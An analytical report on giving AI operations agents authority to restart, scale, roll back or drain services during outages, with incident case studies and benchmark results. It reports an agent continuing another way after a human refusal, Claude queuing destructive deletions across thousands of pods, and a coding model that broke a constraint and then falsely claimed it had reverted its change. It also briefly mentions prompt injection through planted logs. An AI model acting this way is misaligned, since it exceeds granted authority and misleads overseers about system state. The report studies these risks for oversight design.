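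Other considerations suggest that d is low. The testers missed plainly dangerous commands, and a harmful rollback can be harder to spot because it can look exactly like a good one until someone checks the database. The engineer may also be half asleep, and the volunteers in Frech and colleagues' anchoring experiment relied on the numbers they were given regardless of the time of day. None of these studies measured how often on-call engineers reject harmful mitigations, so 60% could be too high or too low.

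Part of d depends on what the approver sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In one of these, the agent asked permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but the script could contain any code. The equivalent for a rollback would be a prompt that shows the version but not the database change.

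Refusals also have to stop the agent. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. In the formula, d should count only harmful actions that a refusal prevents. The same study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a company should be careful about treating a long run of approvals as proof that its engineers trust the agent.

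To estimate d for its own staff, a company could include harmful proposals in practice incidents, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the staff refuse. The approval prompt could also describe the action without recommending it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts written this way, whereas Microsoft's operations agent puts its recommendation beside the approve button.

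### A poor approver does not make the action safe

As d falls towards zero, acting at once comes out better under the formula, however harmful the action is. That is correct if the only options are to act on the agent's proposal at once or to check it first, since a check that catches nothing is not worth waiting for. But the company can also ignore the proposal and leave the engineer to find her own fix.

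Acting at once beats ignoring the proposal only if q·c·M > p·H, where M is the number of minutes that an immediate successful action saves compared with an engineer working alone. If M is 40 minutes, the original example passes easily, with expected savings of $28,000 against expected harm of $12,000. If p rises to 20% and d falls to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, acting at once still beats asking, $8,400 against $6,528, but it no longer beats ignoring the proposal, because the expected harm rises to $48,000. Acting at once then loses $20,000 per proposal compared with ignoring the agent, and asking loses nearly $22,000. The agent should not roll anything back in that action class, and the company would miss this if it checked only the break-even formula.

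A better check would lower p before a person sees the proposal, which is how Anthropic uses its classifier. In a sample of real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so one group may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

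### Acting unless someone objects

A company can also have the agent announce an action and then take it unless someone objects within a set time. Inagaki reproduces a ten-step scale of automation, from Sheridan and Verplank's work in the 1970s, that includes this timed veto. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person "a restricted time to veto", and at level 7 it acts and then informs people. Google's L2 corresponds roughly to level 5 and its L3 to level 7, with no veto step between them.

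Some combat aircraft work at level 6. When a crash into the ground is imminent, the computer tells the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, it pulls up itself. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated levels 5, 6 and 7 for part of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, closing a coolant pipe after a tube rupture. According to Inagaki, level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

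Whether a veto window helps in an outage depends on how response times vary. In the original example, suppose the engineer always takes 12 minutes to decide. A five-minute veto window then adds $3,500 in outage costs and expires before she decides, making it worse than either acting at once or asking for approval.

But the same 12-minute average could come from an engineer who decides after four minutes in 80% of incidents and after 44 minutes in the other 20%, when she has slept through the page. If she can also approve early, a five-minute veto window means an average wait of 4.2 minutes, which costs $2,940. She still reviews 80% of the proposals, which is worth $5,760. The veto is therefore worth $2,820 more than acting at once and $4,020 more than asking, provided harmful proposals are no more common when she is slow to respond.

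A company can use its own response times to set the length of the window. Here each minute of waiting costs $700 and a review is worth $7,200. Judged one minute at a time, waiting is worthwhile only while the engineer has at least a 10% chance of deciding within the next minute. After several minutes without an acknowledgement, the chance is probably lower.

An expired veto window shows only that nobody objected. The engineer may have read the proposal and agreed with it, or she may have been asleep. If the company logs both as approval, it will overestimate how much human review its agent has had. Even when someone is watching, a veto may catch fewer bad changes than an approval step, because an engineer who is unsure can let the time run out.

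People may resist giving a machine this authority. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, consider it necessary when time is critical, but write that it is not obvious whether people will accept it. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes. They suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the person override the machine. An agent that restarts a service while the engineer sleeps fits the first case, but one that reverses a change she just made by hand probably does not.

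### Where expected cost misleads

The formula uses the average cost of a harmful action, and a few disasters can make up most of that average. Suppose 98 of every 100 harmful rollbacks cost $40,000 each and the other two cost about $10 million each. The average is still $240,000. With p at 5%, a $10 million loss occurs about once in 1,000 proposals, so a company that has logged 200 proposals has roughly an 82% chance of never having seen one. A company that hasn't seen one would estimate H at $40,000, put the value of approval at $1,200, and be more confident in letting the agent act than the true figures justify.

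Agents do attempt destructive actions on a large scale. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Even ordinary mitigations can do serious damage when they spread a failure or prolong an overload.

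Even a correct average may be the wrong guide for a company that could not survive the worst case. A large cloud provider can absorb a $10 million loss and recover it over thousands of faster mitigations, but a small firm may go out of business before the savings make up for the loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A simple one is to refuse standing permission for any class of action whose worst plausible outcome would exceed a fixed limit, however rare that outcome is.

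Estimates of p have a similar weakness, because they often come from easy incidents. Suppose 80% of incidents are routine, with a harmful-action rate of 2%, and the rest are unfamiliar, with a rate of 17%. The overall rate is 5%, and at that rate acting at once was the better choice in the original example. But approval is worth $2,880 in a routine incident and $24,480 in an unfamiliar one. Even if the agent's success rate were the same in both, it should act at once in routine incidents and ask for approval in unfamiliar ones. A company that tests its agent only on routine incidents would estimate p at 2%, which is even more misleading.

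Published research is of limited help in estimating p. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, finds comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis. The evidence becomes much less complete as agents move towards changing configurations and carrying out actions themselves, which is where a company needs the estimate.

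Approval can also make an agent look safer in a company's records than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 100 rollbacks, five of them harmful, and an approver rejects three of the harmful ones and no others. The company carries out 97 rollbacks, two of them harmful, so its log of executed actions shows a harm rate of about 2%. If the company removes approval because of that low rate, the rate rises to 5%, although the agent has not changed.

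## How restarts, scaling and rollbacks can make an outage worse

The break-even formula requires an estimate of the harm a wrong action does. A company will struggle to estimate this in advance because the harm depends on the state of the rest of the system. Restarting one copy of a program on a quiet night may affect nobody, while restarting every copy at peak load can overload the database they use and cut off every user. The facts an agent has to check before acting also depend on the action.

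### Restarts

A restart clears bad state from a program's memory, but only temporarily if the code keeps producing it. Restarting the shop's checkout program would have released its database connections, and the bug would have used them up again within about seven minutes. The agent would have seen this happen during its ten-minute watch, but would have missed it if it had stopped watching after five minutes.

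A restart destroys the evidence of what went wrong, along with any half-finished jobs that existed only in memory. An agent can save a copy of the memory first, but this makes the outage longer.

Losing a cache can do more damage. Suppose ten copies of a program each receive 200 requests a second. They keep recent answers in memory and pass only 5% of requests on to a database, which normally gets 100 requests a second and can handle 500. A restarted copy has an empty cache and passes on all 200 of its requests until the cache refills. If one copy restarts, the database gets 290 requests a second, which is within its limit. If three restart together, it gets 670, and if all ten do, it gets 2,000, both of which exceed the limit. The agent therefore has to know how many requests the cache normally absorbs and how many copies it can safely restart at once.

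A restart also works only if everything the program needs at startup is working. During a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, expired credentials led the automation behind Redshift, the company's data warehouse, to replace the machines under some customers' clusters, but AWS could not launch new machines at the time. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the clusters stayed in a "modifying" state and could not process queries. AWS finished restoring them almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

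### Added capacity

Adding copies of a program helps when the program itself is the bottleneck, but the new copies put more load on whatever the program depends on. Adding copies looks like the gentlest of the standard mitigations because it leaves the existing copies running.

Suppose a database accepts 500 connections and each copy of a program opens 20. Twenty copies use 400 connections. If an agent adds ten more copies, five take the remaining 100 and the other five get none. If an older copy then drops a connection, it may be unable to open another, so requests that worked before the change begin to fail. In the shop's incident, extra copies of the new checkout version would also have leaked connections, so the database would have run out sooner.

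An agent can easily mistake a program that is waiting for its database for one that is short of processors, because both respond slowly. Processor use distinguishes them, since a program that is mostly waiting uses little processor time.

Cloud providers also limit how many machines a customer may run. If an agent uses the last of this quota on a service that does not need it, none is left for a service that does. In storage systems, a new machine usually has to copy data from the old ones before it is useful, which adds work to machines that are already overloaded.

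### Rollbacks

A rollback helps when a recent change caused the failure and the older version can still run in the present environment. The older version becomes less likely to run as time passes. Suppose the shop's new release had split the column holding customers' names into two and deleted the original. After a rollback, the old version would query a column that no longer existed, and every payment would fail instead of one in five.

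A release can also keep the same columns but write a new kind of value, such as an order status that the old version does not recognize. After a rollback, the old version starts normally, passes its health checks, and fails only on the affected orders. These orders accumulate while the new version is running. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping each release compatible with the next one's data, but the agent has to check that they did.

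A rollback also removes every other change made since the older version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change). Undoing dozens of changes might remove bug fixes or security patches along with the fault. They expect the problem to grow as AI writes more code, since organizations are aiming for up to four times as many changes. If a team releases ten changes a day and finds a fault after two days, a rollback undoes up to 20 changes to remove one, or up to 80 at four times the pace.

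They recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one part of a program, and patches that an AI system writes and deploys during the incident. Flags are well suited to use without approval, because each change is narrow and an engineer can reverse it at once. But a flag works only where a developer added one beforehand. A patch written during the outage has never run in production, so a company that trusts its agent to roll back has little reason to trust it with patches too.

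### Draining traffic

Operators can also drain a site, which means sending its users to other sites. This helps when one site is faulty and the others are healthy and have room. With N equally loaded sites running at a fraction u of their capacity, draining one raises the load on each of the others to

u × N / (N − 1).

Draining one of three equal sites moves its traffic to the other two. If each site was running at 40% of capacity, the remaining two rise to 60%, which is harmless. If each was at 70%, they rise to 105%, so the drain turns a failure at one site into an overload at both remaining sites. For this reason, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe draining a cell, one unit of serving capacity, as potentially low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak. An agent that drains a site at 3 a.m. should also compare the remaining capacity with the load expected at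 9 a.m., in case the repair takes that long.

Draining the site may also spread the fault. If a particular kind of request crashes the program, draining sends those requests to machines that were still working.

### What can be undone

| Action | How to reverse it | What stays lost | Facts to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Not possible | Memory, unfinished jobs, evidence, the filled cache | Whether the program stores data; whether its dependencies are up and can bear the startup load |
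| Add capacity | Remove the new copies | Requests that failed while the database was full | Connection limits, remaining quota, whether the program is the bottleneck |
| Roll back | Release the newer version again | Orders or records the old version mishandled | Database changes, new data formats, fixes released since |
| Drain a site | Send the traffic back | Requests that failed at the other sites | Spare capacity now and at the next peak; whether the fault follows the traffic |

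Reversing a mistake takes time, even for the three of the four actions that have a simple reverse command and so look safer than a restart. Someone has to notice the mistake, and then the command has to take effect. At the shop, the rollback took five minutes. If it had been wrong, reversing it would have taken about five more, plus the time the agent needed to notice that payments were getting worse.

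Restoring the old settings also does not guarantee that the service recovers, because an action that lasts a few seconds can start an overload that continues after the operator undoes the action.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the original cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, introduced a framework for such failures, using examples from Facebook. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew about similar problems.

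The usual example is a retry storm. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another task cuts its capacity to 600. Clients that get no answer retry, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the server remains overloaded.

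The change can take only a few seconds. Assume that clients wait one second for an answer and then retry once. While capacity is 600 requests per second, the queue grows by 100 requests every second. After six seconds it holds 600 requests, which take a full second to process, so from then on each new request times out before the server reaches it. Every client then sends its request twice, and the server spends its time answering requests that clients have already given up on.

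At this point the standard mitigations behave in unexpected ways:

- Removing the interference achieves nothing, although it was the original cause.
- Adding capacity works only if the total exceeds 1,400 requests a second. An agent that adds 20% will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that the server was not short of capacity.
- A restart throws away the queue, which can end the overload. But if the server comes back with an empty cache and handles only 600 requests a second for the first minute, the storm begins again.
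- Turning off retries brings the load back to 700, which the server can handle. If that is impossible, operators have to hold new requests below 500 a second until the queue clears, which means shutting out almost 30% of users for a while.

A mitigation can also start the storm. If the server consists of ten equal copies, restarting four of them at once cuts capacity from 1,000 to 600, as the interference did. If an agent restarts four healthy copies because of a wrong diagnosis, and they take longer than about six seconds to return, it causes an outage that continues after they are back.

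*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) simulates a queue that fills under heavy load and is still full 600 seconds after the load has fallen. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes a safe shock, a surge from which the system recovers, from an unsafe one that sets off lasting congestion. A restart could be a safe shock on 50 nights without showing how close the service is to its limit, then an unsafe one on the next night, when traffic is 10% higher.

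These failures are rare but account for a noticeable share of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues count four among 15 major AWS outages over a decade. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can use queueing models and simulations to estimate in advance when a service is vulnerable. An agent could use such an estimate as one of its checks, provided somebody has built the model and kept it up to date.

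An agent may have to recognize a retry storm from its symptoms, even though nothing has crashed. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for operations agents, recreates one in a hotel-booking application. The test sets a timeout of 50 milliseconds, allows 30 retries, sends 3,000 requests a second and briefly puts stress on the processors. In the worst case, 3,000 requests become 93,000 attempts. The stress may be over by the time an agent investigates, so an agent that looks for the cause of the first timeouts may find something that no longer needs fixing.

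### Google Cloud, June 2025

Two large outages in 2025 involved several of these mechanisms. Conventional software and human decisions caused, prolonged and ended both, with no language-model agent involved. The details come from the operators' own accounts.

The first began at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report for Ventrata's customers, whose checkouts the outage had affected. The failure was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within quota. On 29 May Google had added code that crashed when it met blank fields in a policy. Nothing triggered the crash until about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, when someone inserted a policy with blank fields and the database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then went into a crash loop, repeatedly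 restarting, hitting the same code and crashing again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency switch that could disable it. The engineers had the switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, including us-central1, so many tasks restarted together that they overloaded the database table they all read at startup, which Google calls a "herd effect".

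The tasks lacked randomized exponential backoff, a standard precaution in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that thousands of copies don't all retry at once. Engineers had to limit the rate of task starts and to move some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* adds this to the first 40 minutes, but Google didn't specify when the count starts.

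The restarts prolonged the outage in the biggest regions, even though the diagnosis and the fix were both right. If an agent had restarted Service Control successfully in ten small regions, that record would have provided no evidence about us-central1. The agent's permission should therefore depend on the size of the target as well as the type.

The outage also shows two problems with rollbacks. An agent comparing the time of the errors with a list of recent software releases would have had to look back two weeks to find the faulty code. Rolling back to a version from before 29 May would also have removed any other changes Google had released for Service Control since then, whereas the emergency switch disabled only the code that failed.

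### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software that manages DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses. One program, the planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic for DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the software still works if one copy fails.

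That night, one enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked, another enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its own, which the clean-up deleted because it was so old. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to apply any further plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

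Each enactor followed its instructions, but the trouble came from acting on a check that was no longer true. An operations agent could make the same mistake, and waiting for approval makes it more likely. If the shop's agent finds at 03:04 that the release made no database change, and somebody runs one at 03:10, an approval at 03:14 authorizes an unsafe rollback. The agent should repeat its checks immediately before acting.

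AWS restored the DNS record at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes. The whole outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, so more than 80% of it came after engineers repaired the original fault.

The next failure was a self-sustaining overload. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's virtual machines, must hold an active lease on each server before it can place new virtual machines there. Many leases had expired during the DNS failure. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several mitigations, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed all the leases.

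A restart helped here because engineers also limited new work. An agent permitted only to restart hosts could have emptied the queues, but they might well have filled up again.

From 5:30 a.m. some customers' load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, also started to fail. AWS's health-checking software had put new virtual machines into service before their network configuration reached them. Working machines failed health checks, passed a moment later and failed again, so the automation kept removing them from service and returning them. The constant switching overloaded the health-checking system and slowed its checks, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. Customers saw more connection errors where too little capacity remained.

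Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic failovers, all the healthy machines came back into service, and the extra errors stopped. They switched the failovers back on at 2:09 p.m. Failed health checks had also caused the automation to terminate machines behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, leaving parts of it short of capacity.

The failover software was designed to stop sending traffic to machines that fail their health checks, which usually protects customers. That morning the checks failed because network updates were slow, so the software removed capacity that customers needed. AWS says it is building a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in a failover. It also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

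### Repeated, conflicting and simultaneous actions

An agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis may act on it again when the alert does not clear. If a service's cache takes ten minutes to refill, an agent that restarts the service and checks it after five minutes will find slow responses and may restart it again. If it keeps doing this, the restarts cause the slowness and the cache never fills, even though the first restart may have fixed the original fault. Google's AI Operator waits for a predefined period before it decides whether a mitigation has worked. That period has to be longer than the service's slowest normal recovery, or the agent will mistake the side effects of a successful action for failure.

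Two controllers can also work against each other. Suppose an agent sees slow responses and adds ten copies of a program that is slow because it is waiting for its database. Processor use per copy falls, so the autoscaler, which measures only processor use, removes ten copies. Responses are still slow, so the agent adds them again. If each copy uses 20 database connections, each round opens and closes 200 connections to the busy database that caused the incident. An on-call engineer can also work against the agent if she restarts the program by hand while the agent is rolling it back.

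Many agents can make the same mistake together. Suppose a company has 50 services that all depend on one login service, and each of the 50 has a copy of the same agent. When the login service slows down, each agent sees timeouts in its own service and restarts it, and all 50 services then reconnect to the login service at once. Fifty engineers might also choose restarts, but they would act at different times, and some would probably mention the login service in the incident channel.

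A company reading an agent's harmful-action rate should also consider whether its agents are likely to make the same error at once. If 50 services each have an agent that does harm in 5% of incidents, and the agents' errors are independent, an incident that reaches every service will bring two or three harmful actions on average. If the agents all make the same error because they use the same model and see the same symptoms, the average is unchanged, but the company may see 19 incidents with no harmful action and one with 50, which its safety checks have to withstand.

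### Automation in published incident reports

Two famous outages are too few to show how often automation makes things worse. The broadest study available comes from the VOID, a public database of incident reports from just under 600 companies. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), researchers searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and the final sample contained 189. The researchers coded each one for the roles automation played, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

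People had to intervene in 75% of these incidents. The VOID (2024) also found that automation often had more than one role in the same incident and could unexpectedly make matters worse, for example through retry storms, misconfiguration, unexpected interactions with other components, or interference with access to logs. It adds that the situations left to people were typically harder to debug than those the automation was built for.

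The 75% is not a failure rate for automation, because the sample leaves out most of automation's successes. When an autoscaler adds capacity and no user notices, nobody writes an incident report. Companies also choose which incidents to publish, and searching for a term like "retry storm" will turn up reports in which automation caused trouble. Nash's slides do not give the share of incidents that automation made worse. The study does support the narrower claim that when automation is part of an incident serious enough to write about, a person usually has to help end it. A company that lets an agent act alone at night therefore still needs someone on call.

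### What a language-model agent adds

Fixed programs caused the failures at AWS and Google. An operations agent can cause the same overloads with the same commands, and it also introduces some problems that fixed programs don't have.

The first is improvisation. An agent with broad write authority can combine commands in an order that nobody has tested, such as draining a site and then restarting every copy at the sites that now carry its traffic, even though each step might pass a check on its own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also warn that agents work at such speed and scale that their failures can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

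An agent can behave differently on the same input, which also makes its mistakes harder to study afterwards. AWS could trace its DNS failure to a particular sequence of events and plan a fix. If an agent chooses a harmful action in 5% of runs, engineers who replay the incident 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing the error, and they may wrongly conclude that a change to the prompt has fixed it.

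Agents also read logs, tickets and other text that may be misleading or planted. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list prompt injection, the use of such text to manipulate a model, among the security risks.

An agent might sometimes do better than a fixed rule. The AWS failover software could not take into account that many of the machines failing their checks were new and still waiting for their network configuration. An agent that read the deployment records might have realized this and left them in service. That is speculation, and Clark and colleagues' finding that agents facing compound failures tend to draw partial conclusions is some reason to doubt it.

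### The thin record of harm

There is little public evidence of operations agents prolonging real outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one run in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the root cause and failed to mitigate the problem. They don't say whether the agent changed anything in production or how much the misdiagnosis prolonged the incident.

The nearest systematic evidence concerns coding tools. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub about widely used coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 of the failures, about 60%, as high or critical severity. Of all 547 failures, 411 involved system degradation and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, the coding tasks closest to an operations agent's work.

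In one case, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it to add code without modifying existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then reported that it had reverted the change when it had not. Separately, it added a library without checking that the platform supported it, which crashed the production service and forced an emergency rollback. The false report matters most for operations work, because an agent that wrongly treats its last action as undone will base its next diagnosis on the wrong system state.

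These cases can't show how often operations agents take harmful actions. Users posted them because something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. Programmers also give their tools different tasks and permissions than an on-call team would. But Al Hasan and Biswas show that agents make harmful changes during ordinary work, without an attacker involved.

Harm from operations agents might also go unpublished for ordinary reasons. Google lets AI Operator act alone only in minor incidents, and companies seldom publish reports on those. When they do, they may blame "automation" without saying whether a language model chose the action. Vendors have little reason to publicize such cases, and a customer who loses 20 minutes to a bad restart may never write about it. The shortage of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how often agents prolong outages.

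## How often agents choose the right mitigation

Researchers can use controlled tests to count the kinds of failures that companies do not publish. They break a running application on purpose, let an agent change it without approval, and check whether the application recovers. No customers are at risk, and the researchers know what the fault was.

### Breaking a live application

SREGym, the test set that includes the hotel-booking retry storm, has 90 such problems. Clark and colleagues set up applications such as a social network and a train-ticket service on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. Simulated users send requests while a tool introduces a fault, such as a wrong port number, a missing setting or a failing disk. The agent can read logs and measurements and run Kubernetes commands to inspect or change the system.

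The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model grades it on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the right component, and the pass mark is seven. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. The agent then tries to repair the application and submits again when finished. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, partly by measuring how many user requests succeed.

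This standard is stricter than mitigation in the ordinary sense. An agent that restored service by adding capacity but left the fault in place might fail it.

Clark and colleagues tested two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and STRATUS, the research prototype built for operations work. Each agent attempted every problem three times, with a 30-minute limit per attempt. The researchers also ran all the problems with background noise. Every five minutes they introduced two minor disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

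| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6% with noise) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

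STRATUS mitigated almost twice as many faults with Sonnet 4.6 as with Kimi K2.5, a weaker model. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for every pair of agent and model, but it sharply reduced the mitigation rate only for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time.

Clark and colleagues trace many of the wrong diagnoses to agents settling on the first plausible abnormality and then reading later evidence as support for it. In one problem, the front end of a shop application lacked a required setting. STRATUS blamed another program's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the software that records requests, and neither inspected the front end in any run. In another problem, the fault was a wrong database password. One agent considered the password several times and saw that the database was reachable and only the application's connection failed, but it still blamed a shortage of memory.

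Codex had the shortest average time to mitigate, 6.3 minutes without noise, and Claude Code took 11.7 minutes. Both averages count a run that timed out as 30 minutes. Even Codex's average is longer than the 4.32 minutes of downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows in 30 days.

### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

Agents often repaired an application they had misdiagnosed. Mitigation succeeded in 68 to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent, model and noise, and in 22 to 62% after a wrong one. Without noise, Claude Code mitigated the fault in 75.6% of runs and both diagnosed and mitigated it correctly in 60.7%, so about one in five of its successful mitigations followed a wrong diagnosis. The share was about three in ten for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6.

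Some of these repairs worked because the agent matched a symptom to a familiar fix, which is the idea behind generic mitigations. In others, the agent saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first explanation and tried something else. In runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 mitigation attempts per run after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one.

In production, each of those attempts would change a service that people are using. STRATUS's 78.5% can't be used as q in the break-even formula, because q is the chance that a single proposed action works. Averaged over right and wrong diagnoses, STRATUS made about 2.6 attempts per run, so only about 30% of its attempts ended the failure. Its success rate on first attempts is probably higher, since hard problems account for more of the attempts, but Clark and colleagues don't report it. With q at 30% in the earlier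 rollback example, acting at once would be worth $3,600 and waiting for approval $7,200. STRATUS undoes a failed attempt before it tries again. An agent that couldn't do this would leave each wrong change in place.

Clark and colleagues also don't report how often each type of action worked. Claude Code and Codex most often used the command that restarts a program, which made up 29 to 40% of their changes, while STRATUS most often edited settings. A company granting permission by action class would need separate success rates for restarts, added capacity and rollbacks.

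### Unfamiliar failures

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 43 are similar to those. The other 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, including disk errors and metastable failures. The agents did much worse on these 13, at least when they had to diagnose the problem correctly as well as repair it. These results are from runs without noise.

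| Agent and model | Mitigated, 34 older problems | Mitigated, 13 new problems | Both parts right, older | Both parts right, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 59.0% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

Clark and colleagues put the differences between kinds of failure at up to 40%, but STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 falls by 46 percentage points. Claude Code is the exception. It mitigated the problem in 29 of its 39 runs on the new problems, about the same share as on the older ones, even though it diagnosed only 15 correctly. If that result holds up, a good agent can restore service in an unfamiliar incident without diagnosing it correctly.

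Thirteen problems are too few to give reliable results. Claude Code got both parts right in 19 of the 39 runs with noise, compared with 11 without it. Noise should not make an incident easier, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

A wrong diagnosis can keep an agent from choosing even a simple mitigation. In the disk problem, a faulty disk returned intermittent errors, and the databases on that machine crashed. In nine runs without noise, no agent scored above 0.22 on diagnosis (the pass mark is 0.78). The agents blamed the application's handling of errors, dropped connections or too many user requests, and none ran the usual checks on the disk. An engineer could move the databases to another machine without knowing the disk was at fault, but she would first have to suspect the machine.

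In the metastable problems, a bad setting combines with a limit on processors or memory, and the limit produces no error messages. Agents usually found the setting but almost never found the limit. In the one run where Codex found the limit, it dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent found both in the same run. Agents sometimes ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, but the limit remained, so the service would presumably still be vulnerable to the next surge.

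Other runs went wrong from the start. In one, a setting made every program spend much of its time clearing unused memory. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, concluded that someone had deliberately slowed the network, and proposed removing a network rule that did not exist. The agent never tried a restart, which would have helped.

SREGym also includes concurrent faults. In one problem, a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring program from starting, while a wrong port number causes user requests to fail. The agent has to see that the port matters more, because users don't notice when the monitoring program is down. Clark and colleagues report one score for all 13 new problems, so there is no separate rate for concurrent faults.

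The 2025 benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench are now mainly of historical interest. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved 66.3% of 86 AIOpsLab tasks in at least one of five runs, compared with 41.9% for the previous best system. But a company can't replay an outage five times and keep the best result. In 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs without fixing anything.

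### Newer models

Other models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and scores have risen quickly on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the test with 17 curated faults. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues published SREGym-Lite results in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (October 2026). They work for Cognition, which sells Devin Oncall, an operations agent. The figures are the best published score for each model, and a run counts only if the agent both found the cause and fixed the system.

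| Model | Agent | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
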